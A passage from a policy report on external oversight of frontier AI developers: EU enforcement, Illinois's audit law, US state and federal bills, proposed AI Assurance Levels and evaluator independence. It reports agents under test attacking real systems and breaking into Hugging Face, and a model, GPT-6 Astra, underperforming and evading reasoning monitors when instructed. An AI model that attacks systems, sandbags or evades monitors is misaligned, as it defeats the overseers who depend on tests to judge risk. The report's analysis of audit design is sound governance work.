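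These powers go well beyond what METR, Apollo or AISI had in the earlier cases, but using them takes skilled people. Before enforcement began, 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, less than half the size of AISI's technical team, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission has tried to narrow the gap by inviting outside bids for technical help, and it appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, Verdict reported in *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

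### The first requests for information

In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice". It had held such talks with developers for a year before it could enforce the rules, and it planned to continue them.

The Commission first used its formal powers in late August 2026, a few weeks after the July incidents in which models under test attacked real systems. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed that the Commission had sent requests for information to some developers of the most advanced models, but did not name them (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, 26 August). Some developers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

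The Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or by an AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model after release. The Commission could learn from the answers what developers think "adequate access" means.

A separate set of requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. Arab 48 later linked that number to safety, but Euractiv and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* both attribute it to the copyright requests. The requests probably date from 24 August, the date given in Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents developers in their dealings with the AI Office. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August,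 but Euractiv had reported the requests three days before that.

Each request was titled "Simple request for information". Developers are legally required to answer, but according to Euractiv they risk a fine for not answering only after they ignore a second request. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building secure test environments to examine such models itself, and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). In October the Commission was still reviewing the developers' replies. Virkkunen said it was advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow.

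Published reports up to early December describe no evaluation under Article 92 and no fine under Article 101. This is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be, because it prefers to talk first and four months is a short time. The first Article 92 evaluation would probably clarify what access developers have to give more than further guidance would, particularly if the developer refused access and went to court.

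## Illinois's audit law and other rules in the United States

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year, rather than giving a regulator the power to test models, as the European Commission has. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Neither California nor New York law has an equivalent audit requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

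The auditor checks whether a company has obeyed the act, which includes following its own published safety rules. This is separate from testing whether the company's models are dangerous, and a company could do well on one and badly on the other.

### Which companies need an audit

The act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European threshold. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computing used to answer questions. A model that gains much of its ability by reasoning for longer could therefore fall below the threshold.

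Only a "large frontier developer" needs an audit, meaning a company that trains such a model and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. This includes a small laboratory owned by a technology giant, but not a start-up with billions from investors and few customers. Such a start-up still has to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents, normally within 72 hours.

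The act addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will, in a single incident, help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control. The definition excludes harm that builds up over thousands of separate conversations, even if the total exceeds these thresholds.

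### What the auditor examines

The audit covers compliance with Section 10 of the act, which contains four main duties. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, including summaries of its risk assessments. It must send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, normally every three months. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk, or whether it follows its framework.

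The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the use of outside evaluators. The act sets no minimum for the use of outside evaluators. A company could write that it consults them when it sees fit, and the auditor would then check the company's conduct against that statement.

The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", and describe and explain any material deviations. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. The assessment of internal controls may be the most useful part of the report, since Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. At Anthropic, for instance, an auditor could check whether the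 Responsible Scaling Officer has ever delayed a release that the rest of the company wanted.

A company must retain an auditor each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until well into 2028 or later. A company also does not have to wait for an audit before it releases a model. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and had assessed Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 by September, so an annual audit would have examined several release decisions after they were made.

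### Who may audit, and what they may see

Auditors must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that brings in such experts could qualify, as could a specialist nonprofit. No state body has to approve the choice of auditor.

The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, but the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The act does not define "financial interest" and expressly allows payment for services, so a firm that earns most of its income from one developer might still be eligible. The act does not stop an auditor's staff from negotiating for jobs with the company they are auditing.

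Auditors have a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the act. It is unclear whether this includes the model itself. The logs and transcripts that show whether a test took place should count as necessary. An auditor who wanted to rerun the test would have a weaker claim to access, because the act requires an audit of compliance. The act does not mention interviews with staff, which auditors would need to judge whether a senior official has real authority.

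For security, the company can restrict the auditor's note-taking, forbid the auditor to copy or keep documents, and require the auditor to work on its premises. These rules address the fear of leaks that makes developers reluctant to give outsiders access. But auditors normally keep a record of their evidence so that others can check their conclusions, and a strict ban on copying would make that very hard.

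### Following a framework and being safe

Suppose a company's framework commits it to run a biology test before each release and to add safeguards if the model scores above 80%. Its engineers spend one afternoon on elicitation, the model scores 60%, and the company releases it without safeguards. With two more weeks of work on the prompts, the model would have scored 90%. The auditor finds that the company ran the promised test on the right model at the right time, and reports full compliance.

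The second company promises two weeks of elicitation and a review by outside biologists. The biologists find the model harmless, but they finish nine days after its release. The auditor reports a material deviation, and the state could seek a fine. The first company kept its rules, although its model is dangerous.

This gives companies a reason to promise little. The act also does not forbid them from weakening their frameworks, though they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development. Had the act applied then, it would have allowed the change provided that Anthropic published its reasons, and the auditor would have had to work out which version of the framework applied to which model.

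OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and the European code. In it, the company commits to running tests before deployment, with performance levels set in advance, and to documenting why it considers any remaining risk acceptable. An auditor can verify both from dated records. But OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by making a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. An auditor could confirm that OpenAI made this judgment but would have little basis for calling it wrong.

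A model is in the middle tier for loss of control if its impact is broadly equivalent to that of an expert human on complex, sustained tasks and it can "reliably evade detection" by a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. GPT-6 Astra succeeded when OpenAI told it to underperform and evade the monitors. This one result may not show that Astra can do so reliably, and OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory. An auditor could still ask whether OpenAI considered the result when it assigned Astra to a tier, and whether it recorded a reason.

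The ban on false statements brings a compliance audit closer to a test of safety. Suppose a company announces that its model cannot help a novice make a weapon, but its own unpublished tests suggest that it can. An auditor who compares the announcement with the test records could report a breach of Section 10. Evaluators with access only to the model would struggle to discover the discrepancy, since they would not know what the company had found. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so an honest mistake based on weak tests would probably not count as a breach.

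### What the public sees, and what a breach costs

The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

The state may not see much more of the report than the public does. The company must send the redacted copy to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General, and it may make the same redactions when they ask for access to the report. Another section exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some. The act does not make clear how they would do so.

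A large developer that fails to commission an audit, breaks its own framework or makes a prohibited false statement can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, whereas the European maximum of 3% would be $15 million. The fine alone is a weak deterrent for the companies that sell the leading models, and the publication of an adverse report may deter them more. The act has no penalty for an auditor who does careless work.

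### California and New York

California's main law on frontier models is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Illinois copied most of its definitions and structure from SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model, but they may lawfully report that none did. The amended RAISE Act follows the same template and takes effect in January 2027. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), both laws rely on developers' own documents, and Illinois adds independent verification.

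In September 2026 California enacted two further laws, which regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 2028, along with procedures for suspending those that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest. These organizations must be independent of the companies they assess in their operations and management. They can accept market-rate fees, as long as these do not depend on the outcome.

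State senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls its framework voluntary in a press release from his office, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Developers do have one reason to use it, which is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive.

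SB 813 became narrower as it passed through the legislature. An earlier version, which the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, defined a covered audit as either a check of compliance with state law or an assessment against an "advanced safety standard". The final text removes the second option, which came closest to a test of safety, and limits covered audits to assessing the internal controls, processes or systems that state law requires. Designated bodies must still show expertise in assessing the risks of AI.

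The second law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors can sell or conduct covered audits. The official summaries of successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that this law also became weaker. One version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit, although a broader rule covers other relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose registration, and the state can refer the case to the Attorney General.

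The table sets these laws beside the main federal proposal, using the terms of the discussion draft that its sponsors released in June 2026.

| Law or bill | Main duty | Outsider's access | Independence of auditors | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; disclose the role of outside evaluators | None required | No audit required | In force since January 2026 |
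| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework and risk information | None required | No audit required | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit of compliance | All materials reasonably necessary | No financial interest either way; fee cannot depend on result | In force January 2027; audits from January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | State sets criteria for verification bodies; developers need not use them | Depends on the audit | No operational or management dependence; fee cannot depend on result | Criteria due by January 2028 |
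| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register | Depends on the audit | No relationship likely to impair independence; no job-seeking during the audit | January 2029 |
| Federal draft | Audit every six months | Full access to records, staff and systems | Licensed auditors, certified by a federal body | Not law |

Illinois developers will need auditors from the day California's criteria are due, a year before the registry has to exist. The first audits will therefore take place before any state has a working system for identifying competent auditors.

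### Federal testing and the FRONTIER Act

The federal government's testing is voluntary for AI companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on this basis. CAISI found security flaws in ChatGPT Agent through such an arrangement, but it cannot fine a company for refusing access.

A draft bill in Congress would give CAISI a larger role. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. It would have private auditors check large developers every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). CAISI would certify the auditors, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation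 Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

In exchange, states would lose for three years the power to regulate how companies build AI models, though they could still regulate how people use AI. Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Critics told Tech Times that they could not see how this differed from abolishing the laws. The federal audit requirement would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed it.

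The sponsors later split the draft into separate bills. The safety rules are now in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which retains review by independent verification organisations. Obernolte's side introduced the bill on 23 July, and it went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought the pieces could be recombined for a vote in December. None of the related bills had reached the House floor by September.

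If Congress passed a three-year freeze at the end of 2026, it would last until the end of 2029 and could displace the first two years of Illinois audits. SB 315 already lets the state designate a federal law with equivalent or stricter rules on audits and incident reporting, which developers can then choose to comply with instead. A developer that made this choice and broke the federal rules would also be violating the Illinois act, so the state could still take it to court. A federal freeze might remove the state's power to do so.

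### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that dismissed its auditor would face no penalty beyond embarrassment.

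The board committee could help make auditors independent. Since 2002, federal law has required a committee of directors, rather than the managers, to hire the auditor of a company listed on an American stock exchange. If the Accord's committees hired the auditors, an auditor who criticised a decision to release a model would not depend on the people who made that decision for next year's contract.

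State law might also give the Accord some indirect force. Illinois bans companies from making misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, so a company that falsely claimed to have an external auditor under the Accord might be liable there.

### Private auditors, state laws and a single federal rule

Supporters of private verification point to financial auditing as a precedent. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* notes that before the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934, investors had no standard way to check a company's financial claims. Shared accounting standards, licences for accountants and an oversight board came later, partly in response to scandals. Fathom wants the same institutions for AI and has a stake in the outcome, since the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names it as the source of that bill. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman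 from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already supported outside audits.

The main worry is that developers will choose lenient auditors. Practitioners described this problem in interviews with Fathom. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, a compliance firm, thinks people will always suspect an auditor of partiality when the client pays, and wants accreditors to supervise the auditors. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company, thinks it is nearly impossible to be a purely independent evaluator at present. Shea Brown, head of the auditing firm BABL AI, says clients cannot tell which firms can do the work.

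The history of financial auditing supports the critics as much as it supports Fathom. Enron chose and paid its auditor, which approved misleading accounts despite decades of professional standards. Congress responded by tightening the rules and creating a public body to inspect auditors. Illinois lets clients choose their own auditors, which is the part of that system that failed, but has not adopted the inspections that followed. California's designation and registry schemes could provide some of the missing supervision, but Illinois does not require anyone to use them.

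Better supervision would not settle what auditors should measure companies against. Illinois asks auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which cover how to gather evidence and stay independent but not how much elicitation is enough. Brown told Fathom that no hard standard defines sufficient testing. Until one exists, auditors will mainly measure a company against its own framework.

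Those who want a single federal rule object more to the number of state laws than to audits. Representative Erin Houchin, who backs the June draft, warned in MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* that fifty different state laws would leave America behind China. In March 2026, the White House also asked Congress to override state laws that impose "undue burdens" and opposed a new federal body to regulate AI, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) also describe an emerging patchwork of laws in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

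So far, three states have comprehensive laws on frontier models, all built on one template, and only Illinois adds an audit. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) treats the three as essentially a national framework already. Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that lawmakers estimate these states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A large developer could therefore hardly avoid them all. Complying with three similar laws has a modest cost for companies of this size, but that cost would grow if other states wrote audit rules that conflicted with Illinois's.

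Opponents of a federal override do not trust Congress to replace the state protections it removes. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, rejects any limit on states' power to protect workers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argues that states have protected the public from technology companies for two decades while Congress stalled. The Senate shared some of this distrust in 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws that included no federal safety rules to replace them. The June draft would require more frequent audits and wider access than Illinois does, and set larger fines, so on audits alone it would be the stronger law while it lasted. Its effect would depend largely on whether those terms survived in the FRONTIER Act and whether CAISI had enough staff to judge the auditors it certified.

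## Proposed standards for auditors: the AI Assurance Levels and others

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but its law does not specify how thorough those audits must be. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues had proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which range from a few weeks' work on one system to continuous checks that should catch even a company trying to deceive its auditors.

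The paper proposing the AI Assurance Levels defines a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders rigorously verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts must draw on "deep, secure access to non-public information", so testing a public chatbot does not count. According to the paper, nobody was doing this as of December 2025, although it calls METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk one of the first audits at the lowest level. It acknowledges that some other professions would not consider work at that level an audit.

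### From one model to the whole company

The paper sets out eight principles for audits. An audit should cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI. It should examine the whole company, with deep but secure access, and continue as the company's systems change. Independent experts should carry it out using a rigorous, repeatable process, state their level of assurance, and report the result clearly enough for outsiders to understand.

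Examining the whole company matters because an auditor who assesses one model correctly can still be wrong about its developer, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The developer may show the auditor only its best-behaved models. It may loosen a filter or add a tool after the audit. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm inside software that chains many actions together. Even if the public product is secure, someone who steals poorly protected weights could run the model without the safeguards that the auditor approved.

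Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse when those conditions change. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, they want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditing standards already allow. This would penalise refusal, whereas at present an outside evaluator can usually do little more than mention it.

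### What each level requires

Each level in the table includes the access of the levels above it. The last column gives the paper's estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Time | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | When possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several checkpoints through an API, written reasoning, output probabilities, filters on or off; a little internal information about one system | That system has no glaring problems, if the company's statements are true | Already |
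| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, computing records, records of decisions, some training data; staff in several departments | The company did what it claimed in the areas sampled, if it is not deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The internals of all models, the training data, internal messages about safety; any system, process or decision | The conclusion is very likely true of the whole company, barring sophisticated deception | Perhaps early 2027 |
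| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the computing hardware; unannounced inspections by several separate teams | The conclusion holds even if the company tries hard to cheat | Perhaps late 2027 |

An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust. The audit can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but not ones that require sophisticated elicitation. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence and can catch negligence or a company that reports only its favourable results. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They took the idea for AAL-4 from arms control, and think it might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

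The dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on large investments beginning soon. AAL-2 is closer, and METR's 11-week investigation at Anthropic was roughly the right length for it. But AAL-2 also calls for accredited auditors, and the accreditation programme is only a recommendation in the paper. California does not have to publish its criteria for verification bodies until 2028. Unless another accreditor appears first, nobody can deliver everything AAL-2 requires, even if some evaluators could already do the work.

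Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. If Illinois expected work at AAL-2, a company that skipped its first audit and paid the maximum $1 million fine might spend about as much as it would have on the audit, apart from the damage to its reputation.

### One claim at four levels

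Suppose a company announces, "We test every model for biological dangers before anyone uses it, inside or outside the company, and none has crossed our threshold." It gives the auditor a list of 20 models.

At AAL-1, the auditor spends three weeks testing the company's most popular model. The auditor can report finding no evidence in that time that this model crosses the threshold, but can only repeat the company's assurance about its other 19 models.

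At AAL-2, the auditor has five months. The auditor reruns some of the company's tests, checks that the model on sale is the one that the company tested, and reads the logs for six models chosen at random. The report can now confirm that the company tested those six as it described. But suppose the staff skipped the tests for two of the 20. The chance that a random sample of six includes neither is

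$$\frac{\binom{18}{6}}{\binom{20}{6}} = \frac{14 \times 13}{20 \times 19} \approx 0.48$$

The auditor would miss the problem almost half the time. Reading the logs for 15 models would cut that chance to about 5%, but no sample from the company's list could reveal a 21st model left off it.

An AAL-3 auditor looks for undisclosed models by tracing how the company used its computing hardware. Suppose the hardware could carry out $10^{27}$ operations in a year and the auditor can account for 97% of them. The remaining $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations would be enough for a training run three times the size of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk, so the auditor can rule out only larger undisclosed runs. To rule out a run at the threshold, the auditor would have to account for 99% of the operations.

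All of this assumes that the computing records are genuine. At AAL-4, the auditor checks the hardware and uses cryptographic logs that would expose tampering, so the conclusion no longer depends on the company's honesty.

Even then, the auditor has established only that every model took the test, and one of them may still have a dangerous ability that the test failed to bring out. The levels mostly measure how much an auditor has to trust the company, and they are a much weaker guide to how reliable the tests are. The paper's example of an AAL-4 conclusion concerns whether a company obeyed limits on fine-tuning. Records can settle that kind of claim, about how a company used its computers, far more firmly than they can show that a model lacks an ability.

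### What three other documents leave to the developer

AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*) comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, SecureBio, AVERI and five other organisations founded in December 2025. The forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, co-wrote the paper on assurance levels, so the paper's support for AEF-1 is not independent.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is a guide for evaluators from government institutes in nine countries and the European Union. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) dates the guide to 24 July. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the industry body's member companies use outsiders but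 does not set rules for them.

The government network and the Frontier Model Forum agree that evaluators must establish what a test measures. The Forum gives the example of a pathogen knowledge test, which may measure general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon. The government network wants evaluators to define what they are measuring before they start, and to check automatic scoring against human judgement on a sample of answers.

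According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1 lets the evaluator choose the measures, the elicitation and the criteria for success. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this freedom for only one of its three kinds of assessment, in which outsiders test a safety claim by new methods. In the second, they check the developer's own tests by repeating them or reviewing the reasoning. In the third, they lend the developer expertise or extra staff, which makes them more like contractors than independent assessors.

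The Network's guide covers only automated tests that already exist, such as the written virology questions that Anthropic used. It excludes red-teaming, tests of how a model tends to behave, trials with human participants, and the interpretation of results. It therefore does not cover Apollo's deception tests or the laboratory trial with 153 novices, and it only partly applies to METR's time horizons and AISI's cyber ranges. In its next guidance, the Network plans to give particular attention to models acting as agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

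| | AEF-1 | International Network's guide | Frontier Model Forum's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The terms of an outside evaluation | How to choose and run automated tests | How developers use outside assessors |
| Independence | Disclosure of conflicts; no payment that depends on the result | Outside its subject | Independent judgement, without detailed rules |
| Transparency | The evaluator's identity, the scope, and limits on access and publication | Records of test choices and changes to the method | Clear methods and results, balanced against secrecy |
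| What the developer still decides | Whether to invite the evaluator back | Access, time and what to do about the result | When outsiders test, how deeply and with what access |

The proposals disagree most sharply about access. The Frontier Model Forum wants developers to provide "only the minimum information necessary" and lets them choose the timing and depth of each assessment. That protects trade secrets, but a developer cannot always know in advance what an evaluator will need. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen their inquiry as they learn more.

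The two also disagree about who counts as independent. The Frontier Model Forum allows a company's own staff to do some open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently separate from the teams that did the original tests. Brundage and colleagues think internal auditors alone can never provide credible assurance. Internal staff may well find more problems because they know the systems better, but outsiders have little reason to believe them when they report finding none.

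Publishing more detail would help, though evaluators have good reasons to keep some of it secret. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators should disclose as much as possible by default, so that others can judge and repeat their work. It makes exceptions for material such as hazardous biological data and methods of breaking safeguards. Those exceptions cover much of what a second evaluator would need to repeat a test for biological weapons, so someone with secure access would have to check the test.

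### Who selects and pays evaluators

Philanthropy and payments from developers fund most organisations that assess AI. Brundage and colleagues say a ban on tying payment to an audit's results is necessary but insufficient, because an evaluator may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. They let the audited company pay at the levels below AAL-3, but at AAL-3 they require the money to come from someone else.

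They also want auditors to avoid depending on any one client. In other fields, a client typically counts as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator whose clients all paid the same fees would need at least seven to stay below 15% and 11 to stay below 10%. The drafters of the European code expected only about 5 to 15 companies to have the duties for the riskiest models. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit. An auditor could also take on clients outside frontier AI.

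*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules have large gaps. Its employment check does not cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose ownership by a competitor of the company under test, but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. It also allows the evaluator's donors to hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

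Some leniency about conflicts of interest is hard to avoid, because many of the people qualified to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. Brundage and colleagues would let recent employees work on narrow technical questions but not lead an audit. The shortage of experts does not justify letting auditors conceal pending job offers, however, since disclosing an offer does not reduce the number of experts available.

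The AI Evaluator Forum was stricter about ownership in its September open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks developers not to use embedded evaluators that a frontier AI company owns or governs, or that do other significant business with one. Such business gives an evaluator more to lose by displeasing the company. Enron's auditor, for instance, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron. However, the letter is not binding and covers only evaluators who work inside a company.

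A developer can also pay an evaluator in free computing credits. These are useful because long tests, such as AISI's cyber ranges, use a great deal of computing. But an evaluator that could not afford its next test without credits depends on the developer much as it would if it took cash. The letter rules out any "payment or other reward" that depends on the findings, which would cover credits promised for a good result, but it cannot stop an evaluator from fearing that a bad result will end the supply of credits.

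*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that an independent nonprofit, rather than the developers, select and pay evaluators. Each leading developer would pay a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, perhaps 0.05%, into a common fund run by the nonprofit. At the spending levels the paper cites, that comes to about $10 million to $50 million per company. An evaluator working with only one developer would have to rotate off after a set period.

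Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that $50 million would buy about 50 audits at AAL-2. The few hundred specialists in the field could hardly carry out that many for every leading company, so the fund might run short of auditors before money.

Koivula and Tlaie's proposal deals well with how evaluators are chosen and paid. But contributions to its fund would be voluntary, so a company that disliked a report could stop paying. They also want the Frontier Model Forum to start the fund and provide the initial money, which would give developers early influence over its rules. A developer would still decide how much access each evaluator got. Bak-Coleman makes the same objection to AEF-1, which cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report to protect its future access.

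Brundage and colleagues also mention that auditors could be paid by insurers, who lose money if they underestimate a risk, or from a pool that a regulator administers. They do not choose between these models, because there is little evidence about how well any of them works, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

### Whether it is too early for standards

Writing standards now could entrench poor methods. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively, and that tests become less accurate as systems grow more complex. NIST, the US government's standards institute, planned a general standard for AI testing that avoids prescribing methods, partly because methods are changing so much. Developers may also train models for whatever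 test a standard specifies, which would raise scores without improving safety.

SWE-bench Verified went from industry standard to discredited benchmark in about a year. If a law had required companies to report their scores on it, they would have had to keep reporting a misleading number until legislators changed the law.

But without any standards, results are hard to compare, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges. Among the rules METR tried on GPT-5.6 Sol were counting cheating as failure and discarding runs that involved cheating. If one evaluator used the first rule and another used the second, a buyer or regulator could not tell from their results which of two models was more capable.

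The Network's guide recommends that evaluators score all models' answers in the same way, but allows them to vary the prompts and settings when the aim is to find the most each model can do. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), proposes standardising reports instead. Under this standard, developers would disclose what their chemical and biological tests measure, how they ran them and how the results affected decisions. OpenAI's playbook takes a similar approach.

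The objection is strong against a law that names a particular benchmark but has little force against rules on disclosure, conflicts of interest and payment, because these do not depend on the state of testing science. But even a report template needs some flexibility, and members of the Network have not agreed on how much, according to UK AISI.

But disclosure will not make two different tests comparable. Brundage and colleagues suggest measuring whether auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. An oversight body could give two teams the same model, access and time, and publish the difference between their findings. Their method would be a reasonable candidate for a standard if the teams regularly agreed, but requiring either team's method would be premature if their results were as far apart as METR's estimates for Sol.

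## Evaluators inside a developer: METR at Anthropic

An auditor who follows the stricter proposed standards needs access to far more of a company than one unreleased model. In September 2026, Anthropic promised outsiders that kind of access. By mid-October, six METR employees had office space at Anthropic and could use much the same internal systems as its risk staff. Three weeks later, METR published its first major findings from Anthropic's internal data, but it had done that work under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic remove much more from the published version.

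### What a test of the finished model misses

Apollo Research argued on 29 September that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. METR had made a similar case in January 2025, in a post on how models can be dangerous before their public release. Even evaluators inside a company can miss an incident if nobody is watching when it happens. AISI was running its own tests in July when agents targeted real people, and nobody was monitoring them live.

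Models that a company uses internally may have weaker safeguards than the ones it sells. They may also have permission to change code, run commands and reach critical systems, as Apollo Research points out in its work on internal deployment. Internal use is already extensive at Anthropic, where Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code added to production software in August 2026, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

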